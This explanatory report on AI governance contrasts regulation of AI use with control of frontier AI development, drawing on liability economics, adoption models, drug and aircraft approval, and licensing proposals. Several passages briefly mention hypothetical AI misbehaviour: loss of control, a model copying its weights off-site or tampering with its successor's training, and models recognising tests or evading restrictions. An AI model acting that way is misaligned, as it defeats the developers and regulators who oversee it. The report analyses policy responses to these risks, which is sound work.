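# AI regulation and control of AI development: two tasks of AI governance

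## What is governed, and when: products in use and systems being built

AI governance consists of the laws, public agencies, company policies and international agreements that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. In 2025, US state lawmakers alone introduced more than 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as fake videos, biased decision software and AI systems that escape human control. The press calls all of these "AI legislation", and the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* points out that this makes it hard to see what any given law is for.

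Some writers divide AI governance into two tasks. The first, regulation, is to deal with the harms that AI products do to the people who use them or live with them. The second, control, is to decide whether, when and how fast companies may build more capable systems, so that people do not lose control of them. What a rule governs (the use of a system or its development) is a separate question from when it takes effect (before harm or after it). A government can act on a product before it does harm or punish a developer afterward, so the common shorthand that regulation reacts and control prevents confuses the two questions.

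### The life of a frontier model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write code, summarise a contract or describe a picture. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of data instead of programming these skills by hand. The data runs through a network of connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes errors. A model has billions or trillions of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

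Work on a new model starts with research, when staff test designs in small experiments, collect data and arrange computing power. An authority that wants to intervene this early can inspect little except the inputs, above all the chips. Few companies supply these. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for designing AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Governments can restrict who buys the chips, as US export controls do, or make the owners of large computing clusters report them, as a 2023 order by President Biden did until the Trump administration rescinded it. Rules on chips don't distinguish between uses, so they affect a climate modeller as much as a weapons designer.

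The next stage is the training run. The standard measure of its size is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, written in FLOP (floating-point operations). A laptop performing 50 billion operations a second would need more than 60 million years to reach 10^26 FLOP. An authority can require developers to report runs above a given size, or forbid such runs without a permit, and the company that rents out the computers can enforce the ban by refusing the job. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to training after the main run and to extra computation while the model is working on an answer.

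Once a model exists, the developer tests it, for instance for its ability to find software flaws or help someone make a pathogen. Lawmakers can make such tests compulsory or bring in outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute. But performance in tests does not reliably predict risk in real use, and models have become more likely to tell tests from real use.

A company can use a model internally before any customer sees it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal use "internal deployment", meaning that a system is available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a model inside the company may have permissions that customers' copies lack, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. The most important use here is *automated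 AI research*, in which AI systems work on improving AI. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose stated goal is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which each generation of models speeds up the development of the next. An authority could place inspectors on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. Without inspectors, it has only the information the company chooses to disclose, because customers have not used the model and cannot report problems with it.

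The developer then releases the system, either as a paid service or as downloadable weights. Product law traditionally starts to apply at this point. An authority can require approval before release, attach conditions, or order a service off the market, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

After that, an employer might build the model into a recruiting system, or a hospital might build it into a diagnostic one. The agencies that already oversee employers and hospitals can then step in, as can the courts. Because these bodies see how the model is used, they can set a maximum error rate for a diagnosis, which no rule about chips could do.

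The stages overlap in practice. A model in internal use may be writing code for its successor while an older version is on sale. Kwon and Casper attribute many of the gaps they find in current frontier AI laws to the assumption, inherited from product law, that development ends before deployment begins.

### Two questions, four combinations

*Use regulation* means rules on how people sell and apply AI systems. *Development control* means public power over whether, when and how fast companies train more capable systems or use them internally. On timing, *advance regulation* (lawyers say "ex ante") puts duties, tests or approvals ahead of the harm, while *after-the-fact regulation* ("ex post") brings fines and lawsuits once something has gone wrong. Crossing the object of a rule with its timing gives four combinations, each with an example:

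| What the rule governs | In advance | After the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Approval of a medical AI before sale | A lawsuit over a biased hiring tool |
| Development | A permit for a training run | A fine for an unreported training incident |

The hiring lawsuit is a real case, *Mobley v. Workday*, which dates from 2023. Job applicants accuse Workday, which makes recruiting software, of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company in June 2026. By November the two sides were fighting over who may sue together. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes filings in which Workday argues that it only supplies the software and made no hiring decisions, and tries to break up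 an age claim that more than 15,000 people have joined. The applications at issue span six years, so if the plaintiffs are right, the software discriminated against applicants for a long time before any court could rule on it.

Medical AI is treated differently, through product regulation that is preventive. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices, including software, before they go on sale, so it can reject a faulty diagnostic tool before it is used on patients.

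California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, is an example of after-the-fact regulation of development. Developers must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days according to Kwon and Casper. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company that fails to report, whatever the outcome of the incident. The law also addresses internal use, so it applies before release as well as after.

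Permits for training runs exist mainly in proposals. The Institute for Law & AI describes a version in which a developer planning a run above some compute threshold would need a licence, and cloud companies could not start the run without government approval.

Actual rules do not always fit into one category. Lawsuits compensate people after harm occurs, but the prospect of being sued also makes companies careful beforehand. A company's internal use of a model is part of development when the model is used to build its successor, but resembles any other business use when the model sorts invoices. A rule that only requires a company to file a safety plan before training a model applies in advance but does not control development, because it gives nobody the power to refuse permission. Development control requires that power, which is why it is much more contentious than a filing requirement.

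The trade-off between acting early and acting late is not specific to AI. Acting early makes most sense when damage is fast or hard to undo, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would reserve controls on computing for harms too large for anyone to compensate. But early rules require predicting the harm, and they may also restrict a lot of harmless activity. Acting late lets a society learn from what happened, but victims bear the loss first and then have to sue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma": early measures may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. The problem is most acute at the frontier of AI development, where scientific understanding is weakest.

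### What counts as losing control

*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, or can do so only with great difficulty. Many definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses nearly the same words and adds that people could cause this deliberately by releasing highly autonomous systems.

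*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions of loss of control in laws, reports and research papers and found no consensus. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not imply that the loss is permanent. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much broader definition, which seems to cover any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, including many buggy programs.

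Stix and colleagues suggest sorting loss of control into three bands, according to how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. The band affects when a rule needs to apply. An ordinary lawsuit after the harm may be an adequate response to deviation, but not to strict loss of control, which people might not survive.

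### Who has drawn the line before

Matthew Scherer, a practising attorney, made a similar distinction in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), well before the present generation of models. He separated a loss of local control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, where no human can. He argued that the difficulty of controlling a finished system makes it hard to limit harm later, but no harder to direct development in advance.

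Scherer noted that people could develop AI without visible facilities, in scattered places, out of components that strangers had made for other purposes, and with inner workings that outsiders could not examine. He nevertheless expected large, visible companies to lead, particularly if computing power turned out to be crucial, which it did. He was less hopeful about institutions because courts must wait for somebody to bring a case, and agencies, which can act first, write rules so slowly that a product may already have done its harm or gone out of date.

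Scherer's remedy stops short of controlling development. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, while everyone in the supply chain of an uncertified one would be liable without proof of fault, each for the full sum. A company could still sell uncertified AI if it accepted that risk. Only the testing rules would apply directly to development. They might, for example, bar testing on networked computers or above a certain level of computing power, and developers who followed them would escape the stricter liability during tests. Scherer would therefore influence development in advance mainly by changing what it costs. He allowed that a truly catastrophic risk might call for something closer to drug approval.

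*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for a public power to refuse some AI developments. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, separates developments that governments must prevent or prohibit from those they must manage. He would prohibit chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and manage powerful general systems, some of which already exist. The essay's eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, explains that prohibiting something by law requires precise definitions and practical ways to check compliance, while management can tolerate grey areas if the institutions are strong.

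The chapter proposes that developers report any model that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total or runs faster than 10^18 FLOP per second. Hard caps would start at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 per second. The chapter also proposes stricter liability and tiered licences. The lowest tier would require only notification, while the highest would require quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before development. Aguirre concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and that better algorithms may force the caps down or make them irrelevant. He classes the licences as "regulation", though the highest tier would do what others mean by control.

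*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) contrasts regulating particular applications with regulating AI as a technology. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) treats use and development as separate objects of regulation. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues for rules that apply before development starts.

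This vocabulary is not settled, and "development control" is not a standard term. Authors also disagree about what counts as "reactive". Malgieri and Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, criticize AI regulation for relying on reactive tools and propose requiring licences before deployment. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, finds that lawmakers in the United States and the EU are already turning to risk regulation because AI strains the traditional liability model. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, calls risk regulation reactive, including the EU's AI Act, although the Act imposes duties on some products before they reach the market. The word "deploy" is also ambiguous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research group Apollo Research, examined how legal texts use the word and found that in most cases it could cover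 more than public or commercial release. On that reading, a company may have deployed a model it has not released.

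## The case for controlling development before control is lost

Supporters of development control do not have to think that fines and lawsuits are useless. They can accept that both work well enough against biased hiring software and still doubt that either would work against an AI system that people can no longer stop. Their argument has four premises:

1. Penalties that follow harm work only if somebody notices the harm, a responsible party can pay for it, and lawmakers have time to correct the rules.
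2. Loss of control could remove all three of these conditions.
3. Loss of control could begin during training or internal use, before the developer has sold anything.
4. A public authority could reduce the risk by acting during development, at a cost worth paying.

If all four are true, governments should have some power over development before harm occurs. Someone who rejects only the third could settle for a safety test before release, like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices.

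### What lawsuits need

The Workday case meets all three conditions in the first premise, though slowly. The rejected applicants know they were rejected, the company can pay, and a court order would still do some good. But some rules can be enforced without meeting all three conditions. California, for example, can fine a developer for failing to report an incident even if the incident hurt nobody. So the premise is true of liability for harm, but not of every rule that takes effect after the fact.

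How far the second premise is true depends on how bad the failure is. All three conditions still hold in what Stix and colleagues call deviation. In a bounded loss of control, the damage may exceed what any company can pay. All three conditions fail together only in a strict, permanent loss of control. This payment problem therefore arises well short of human extinction, and a supporter of advance rules can base much of the case on it.

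The right time to act is harder to judge. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, describes how governments usually wait for a serious harm, then hold hearings, appoint a commission and impose new requirements. That could work if small failures come before serious ones, and developers have already reported some during testing. But these warnings are useful only if someone can act on them. The article proposes a council of AI companies and US security officials that would meet weekly and have to make decisions before the evidence is complete.

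### Why a developer may skip a worthwhile precaution

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the conditions under which safety rules do better than lawsuits in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Both are ways of making people careful. Liability makes them pay for the harm they cause, while a safety rule makes them take precautions whether or not harm follows. Shavell's comparison depends on four things:

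- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves decisions about care to the people who run the activity, which is an advantage if they understand the risk better than the government does.
- **Ability to pay.** People who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** The same is true of people who may never face a suit, because the harm is hard to trace, slow to appear or spread thinly over many victims.
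- **Administrative cost.** Courts cost money only when harm occurs, while inspectors cost money every year.

Liability is well suited to a case where a tree falls on a neighbour's garage, because the tree's owner knows its condition, can probably afford to pay for the damage, and will certainly face a claim from the neighbour. Shavell considers liability poorly suited to nuclear accidents and widespread exposure to carcinogens.

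Some considerations favour governing frontier AI through liability, and others favour safety rules. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. Liability also usually costs less to administer, but few companies train frontier models, so supervising them would be cheap relative to the harms at issue. Safety rules are favoured because developers might be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or might never be sued for it. If the harm is large enough, these two concerns can outweigh the other considerations.

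The reason is clearest in the formal version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm an accident does. Society wants to minimise

*x + p(x)h*.

A company with assets *y*, which victims will sue with probability *q*, minimises something else:

*x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}*.

Whatever part of the harm exceeds the company's assets drops out of its calculation.

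Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Half a percent of $10 trillion is $50 billion, so society gains five times what the precaution costs. But suppose the developer can lose at most $500 billion, because that is all it is worth. The precaution is then worth only half a percent of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, to the developer, so it does not spend the $10 billion. It would not spend that much even to remove the risk altogether, since 1% of $500 billion is only $5 billion. It would need to have $2 trillion at stake for the precaution to break even. All this assumes that victims are certain to sue and win. If there is only an even chance that they will, the precaution is worth $1.25 billion to the developer.

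The example considers only financial motives. Executives live in the same world as everyone else and presumably don't want to wreck it. But a rival that skips the precaution has $10 billion more to spend on its next model, so a company that takes the precaution may fall behind.

Larger damages would not help if the company already cannot pay the ordinary award. In his 2008 survey of accident liability, Shavell explains that courts can raise awards to make up for injurers who sometimes escape suit. If only half of them are sued, for example, courts can double the damages. That remedy depends on the company being able to pay the larger award. Insurance would not solve the problem either, because the insurer would need $10 trillion of its own.

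A tax on expected harm might do better than liability because, as Shavell points out, it does not require the company to have assets on the scale of the possible damage. In the example, the developer would owe $100 billion without the precaution and $50 billion with it, so it would spend $10 billion on the precaution to save $50 billion in tax. Shavell also lists minimum asset requirements and criminal liability among the remedies for injurers who cannot pay. A shortage of assets therefore does not by itself show that a government must be able to stop a project. However, somebody has to estimate the 1% and 0.5% risks before setting the tax, and an agency that can do that has most of what it needs to write a safety rule.

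Negligence law has another gap, which matters more for development than for most activities. A company that takes due care owes nothing for the harm it still causes, so the law gives it no reason to do less of the activity. Shavell mentions research and development as something courts would find difficult to include in a standard of care. A jury might well blame a developer for skipping a test, but is much less likely to ask whether the company should have trained the model at all, or trained it when it did. Under strict liability, the injurer pays regardless of fault, so a company does have a reason to consider how much of the activity to do, but again only for harm up to the value of its assets.

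In Shavell's model, it is usually best to combine a fairly low safety standard that everyone must meet with liability that makes the riskier parties do more. In one of his examples, parties could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If each has $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone works better than a uniform standard, and combining them works better still. If each has $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the standard works better than liability, and adding liability gains nothing. Even those parties could pay for 60% of the worst accident, while the AI developer above could pay for 5%.

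### Trouble before the first sale

People outside an AI company could in principle sue it over an accident with a model it never released, because accident law does not depend on a sale. Shavell's standard cases involve strangers, such as drivers and pedestrians. The third premise is therefore not an objection to lawsuits.

A product regulator normally steps in when a product is sold, so it has no such opportunity when a developer uses a model without selling it. Approval at release comes too late if the model has already copied its weights to outside computers or tampered with the training of its successor. Harm is also harder to notice without customers to report it. The argument therefore supports development control as well as stricter product approval.

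The premise is more convincing for internal use than for training. A half-trained model usually has few ways of acting on the world, while a finished model in internal use has many more, especially if it is helping to build its successor. Someone persuaded by this could reasonably want inspectors at the company and still see no need for permits before training. Requiring a permit would let the authority act before the dangerous model exists, but with much less evidence about what the model can do.

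As stated, the premise is only about what could happen. No economic model can settle how likely it is, or whether current AI models show any sign of it, because these are empirical questions.

### Whether delay teaches enough to be worth it

The fourth premise involves a trade-off. Slowing a useful technology means giving up some of its benefits every year, but it lets people learn more about the danger before they are committed to the technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman worked out when this trade-off is worthwhile.

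In their model, every sector of the economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not have a disaster in store. If disaster strikes, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. With the two technologies equally suited to a sector, a planner should adopt the new one there when

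*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* × [ *Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>) ].

The left side is the immediate gain, the output of the new technology minus that of the old. The right side is the expected loss. Its first three symbols are the current belief that a disaster is coming at all (*μ*), the rate at which it would arrive (*λ*) and the chance that the sector cannot switch back (*η*). The bracket contains the output the sector would permanently forgo and the damage it would permanently suffer, where *δ* is the damage as a multiple of output, *ρ* is the discount rate and the *g*s are growth rates.

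Surprisingly, if potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster (a higher *g*<sub>N</sub>) should eventually spread more slowly. A disaster does more damage as the technology becomes more capable, while a short delay gives up little of a long and prosperous future. With a 4% discount rate, the net damage is multiplied by about 71 when the technology grows at 2.6% a year and by 500 when it grows at 3.8%.

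Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial disaster probability of 20%, an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, damage of one to five times output, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology. With these figures, 20 years without a disaster lower its estimated probability from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years at the slower of the two growth rates they consider and almost 60 at the faster one. Companies would adopt the technology sooner, because they bear only part of the damage.

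These numbers should not be taken as forecasts. The 20% was set by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model is also meant to cover lesser disasters. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement raises the best rate of adoption. The same may be true if rules can prevent misuse directly.

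A bigger limitation for this report is that the model covers the adoption of AI and leaves out its training. The technology improves at a fixed rate whatever anybody does, and it harms only the sectors that use it. Acemoglu and Lensman derive taxes on use and a temporary ban on use in the most dangerous sectors, both of which regulate use in advance. One could treat automated AI research inside a company as one of those sectors, and the reasoning would carry over fairly well, but they do not take this step.

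They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, challenges this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls learning that doesn't depend on use "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the system. Laboratory tests can reveal a drug's side effects, but they are much less likely to reveal how a social media algorithm affects a country, because the effect depends on how millions of people respond to the algorithm and to one another.

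If a planner can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it, even a cautious planner may have reason to start. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each period it is used. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average, so a planner who could learn nothing would not use it. But if full use in the first period reveals whether the damage is real, the planner can stop in the bad case and continue in the good one. The second period is then worth 0.7 on average, so the two periods together gain 0.5, without discounting the second.

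That calculation assumes the planner can stop. If adoption is irreversible, the planner loses 0.2 in both periods, and with these numbers even a partial trial is not worthwhile. Gans finds that irreversibility should make a planner who is optimistic about AI adopt it more slowly, even when the planner can learn about AI only by using it. A mildly pessimistic planner may still want a limited trial. In a later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he accepts that the consequences of AI are likely to be hard to reverse, and recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

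Gans is right about many of the harms he considers, which include misinformation and lost jobs. His reply is weaker on loss of control, and he hardly claims otherwise, since he associates catastrophic harm with a future general AI rather than current systems. He also describes the 2023 open letter from AI researchers and others as calling for "a pause on AI adoption", but the letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies could still have sold GPT-4, and regulators could have kept learning from its use.

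Still, his point applies to development in one respect, because researchers cannot test a model until someone has trained it. If safety research needs capable models to study, a halt to training also prevents some of the learning that was supposed to justify the halt. Small, contained experiments avoid part of this problem if the containment works.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology scholar David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what harm it will do, and that by the time people know, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed its design and use, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of leaded petrol. Decades later they could see the problems, but by then societies depended on cars.

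People often cite the Collingridge dilemma in favour of early control of AI. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because systems change quickly, their workings are opaque, they spread across many sectors and their failures can cascade. But the dilemma is as much an argument against early rules as against waiting. Businesses and governments may come to depend on systems they cannot easily withdraw, but an authority that acts now may restrict the wrong thing. Opacity, for example, makes it harder both to predict a system's effects early and to correct them later.

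Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that he also recommended keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Frontier AI looks like the kind of technology he warned about, since it has few developers and relies on enormous training runs.

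Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identified a problem with this advice. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how bad the mistakes might be. Collingridge had said that such predictions were impossible at an early stage, but Croy replied that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could foresee much more about it than people in 1908 could about the car.

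Nobody can say which model, if any, will escape control, but people can name some of the warning signs, such as a model evading its restrictions during a test. That knowledge may be enough to justify giving an authority the right to inspect AI projects and to stop one if it finds something alarming, though it is too little to justify detailed rules for systems that do not exist. Such a power is also easy to correct, because the authority can leave it unused. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues along these lines that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep options open.

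### How far the argument goes

The four premises support some power to control development in advance, and that power has to include the ability to refuse permission. In Shavell's model, a party may not start the activity until it meets the safety standard. If a developer could fail the standard and carry on, the rule would have no more effect than the lawsuit it was meant to supplement.

Shavell's four conditions and the models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans do not address which institution should have the power to supervise AI development. The case for a new institution requires the further premise that existing agencies lack the necessary access, staff or legal authority, and that lawmakers cannot easily give them what they lack.

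A ban needs even more justification. In the liability example, a developer that takes the $10 billion precaution leaves an expected harm of $50 billion, for a total cost of $60 billion. Forbidding the system would be better only if its benefits were worth less than $60 billion. Supporters of a ban can rightly reply that $10 trillion is far too low a value to put on the harm of human extinction. If the estimate of that harm is high enough, even a small remaining risk outweighs very large benefits. But the case for a ban then depends on that estimate and on the claim that no available precaution makes the risk small enough. It also depends on whether developers in other countries would obey the ban, since careless developers could take the lead if only careful ones complied.

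Supporters of development control divide over these extra premises. Some want pacing, or slowing frontier development so that safety research and public institutions can keep up. Examples from 2026 are Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing US companies. Others want prohibition. Aguirre, for example, would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence. The 2023 letter fell between these positions. It called for a halt of at least six months for the most powerful systems, and a government moratorium if the companies refused.

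The disagreement is largely about how much extra time would help. Pacing makes sense if another year of work makes the next model noticeably safer, or at least shows whether it is dangerous. But if the danger begins at a level of capability that nobody knows how to make safe, slower developers will still reach it, and the delay helps only if somebody solves the problem first. Supporters of prohibition doubt that anyone will solve it in time, so they want developers to be allowed to proceed only after safety has been demonstrated, rather than after a set delay.

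## The case that ordinary regulation can act in advance

Companies in several industries already have to show that a product is safe before it can be used. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until a government agency agrees that it is safe and effective. An aircraft maker needs approval for a new design before airlines can fly passengers in it. People who see AI as a matter for ordinary regulation therefore think the contrast between regulation and control is false. In their view, governments have known for decades how to refuse permission in advance, and AI just lacks a competent regulator.

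### Approval before sale

US drug regulators could at first act only after a drug was on sale. Under a 1906 act, companies submitted nothing to the government before selling a drug, and officials had to prove in court that its label was false. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes the case of Banbar, a horsetail weed extract that its maker promoted for diabetes. Officials produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the seller. The law changed only after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned 107 people, many of them children. From 1938, manufacturers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe. But according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, the drug could go on sale if the agency raised no objection within 60 days.

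In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data incomplete and refused to approve it. Doctors in Germany and Australia soon linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide from being sold in American pharmacies, but the drug still did damage in the clinical trials that came before sale. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that while the application was pending, the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 people in barely supervised trials. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having deformed infants.

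In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for both approving drugs and testing them on people. The FDA's silence no longer counted as approval, and companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to give the agency a detailed plan before testing a drug on people, and report to it during the trial.

A drug company first tests a drug on animals, then sends the results to the FDA with its plan for human trials. According to an FDA manual, the trials may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". The head of the responsible review division usually makes that decision. Under FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to the volunteers and too little information to assess that risk.

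After the trials, the company applies to sell the drug. *Refusal to approve an NDA*, a federal rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US regulations), lists 20 grounds on which the agency can refuse. They include tests that show the drug is unsafe, tests that fail to show it is safe, and the company's refusal to let inspectors in. The company can demand a hearing. If it loses, it can go to a federal appeals court, as Judge Russell noted in *Bentex Pharmaceuticals Inc v. P Richardson*. Doubt counts against the applicant throughout this process, whereas in the Banbar trial it counted against the government.

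This protection can also block useful drugs. According to Tantibanchachai, the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Some of the missing drugs presumably did not work, and the law was meant to keep those off the market. Others may have been useful drugs that companies abandoned because the trials cost too much. We can't tell from the totals how many there were of each.

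Aircraft certification follows a similar pattern. The manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a design certificate and uses analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets published safety standards. The FAA also approves the production system and certifies each aircraft. An airliner cannot carry passengers without these certificates, and the FAA can later ground a type it has approved. It did so with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, which is a warning for any AI regime that relies on assessors with ties to the developer.

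### Pre-release tests for AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the first detailed case for treating frontier models this way. Its 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that regulators could not just wait and police how models were used, because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model are unreliable, and models spread quickly. Meta, for example, had offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within a week people had posted the weights on public websites.

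Under their proposal, a risk assessment would determine how a developer could release a model. A model that posed no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer would limit access to the weights and monitor the model for perhaps 12 months. A model with both dangerous and safe uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If the developer could not control a severe risk, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it. Anderljung and colleagues thought developers might eventually need a licence to release a model, but that requiring one for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

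Dario Amodei had preferred disclosure rules because he thought lawmakers who acted too early would probably miss the real dangers. In June 2026, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the hacking ability of his company's Claude Mythos Preview showed that disclosure was no longer enough, and that the FAA was now the right example to follow. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

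The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the most capable models and publish its own assessment. An agency could then act if the developer had skipped a step, if the evaluator lacked qualifications, independence, time or access, or if either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe.

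Anthropic has an interest in what these rules require because it would have to obey them, but its proposal went further than that of its main competitor, OpenAI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan of the same month cannot block a release.

Speed is a problem for any such scheme. Amodei complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. An AI model would be obsolete by then, so an approval system for AI would amount to a ban unless it worked in weeks or months.

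### Licensing the operator

A government can also license the people and organisations that carry out a dangerous activity. Airlines and pilots need their own certificates, even if every aircraft they fly is certified. The US programme for dangerous germs and toxins is a better precedent for AI, because it applies inside laboratories that have nothing to sell. Most people may not lawfully hold a listed agent unless they register with the government and undergo a security risk assessment. They must then follow rules on handling the material and admit inspectors.

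Anderljung and colleagues cite this programme, and the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights, in support of licensing AI development. They think a licence for release might not be enough, because thieves could steal a model before its release, companies use models internally first, and some developers may never intend to release theirs. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models' weights from theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. The government could subsidise smaller companies that would struggle with the cost.

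A developer without this licence could not lawfully train the model. The proposal comes from the literature on regulation, but it is a form of development control.

### Supervising the whole company

Bank regulators supervise the bank as a whole instead of approving each loan. To get a charter, a bank's founders must show that they have enough capital, a sound business plan and suitable managers. Examiners then inspect the bank on a regular cycle, and at the largest US banks they work on site all year. They read loan files and internal risk reports, rate the bank, and tell managers what to fix. If the managers don't fix it, the supervisor can order the bank to stop a practice, can remove the people responsible and, as a last resort, can close the bank. A bank can dispute a finding within the agency and challenge a formal order in court.

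The main attempt to apply this to AI is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In it, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate large AI developers as companies and give less weight to particular models or uses. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a bank's mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI developers resemble banks because developers keep changing their models after release, and because a flawed model can affect other models if its developer uses it to build a successor or to monitor the company's security.

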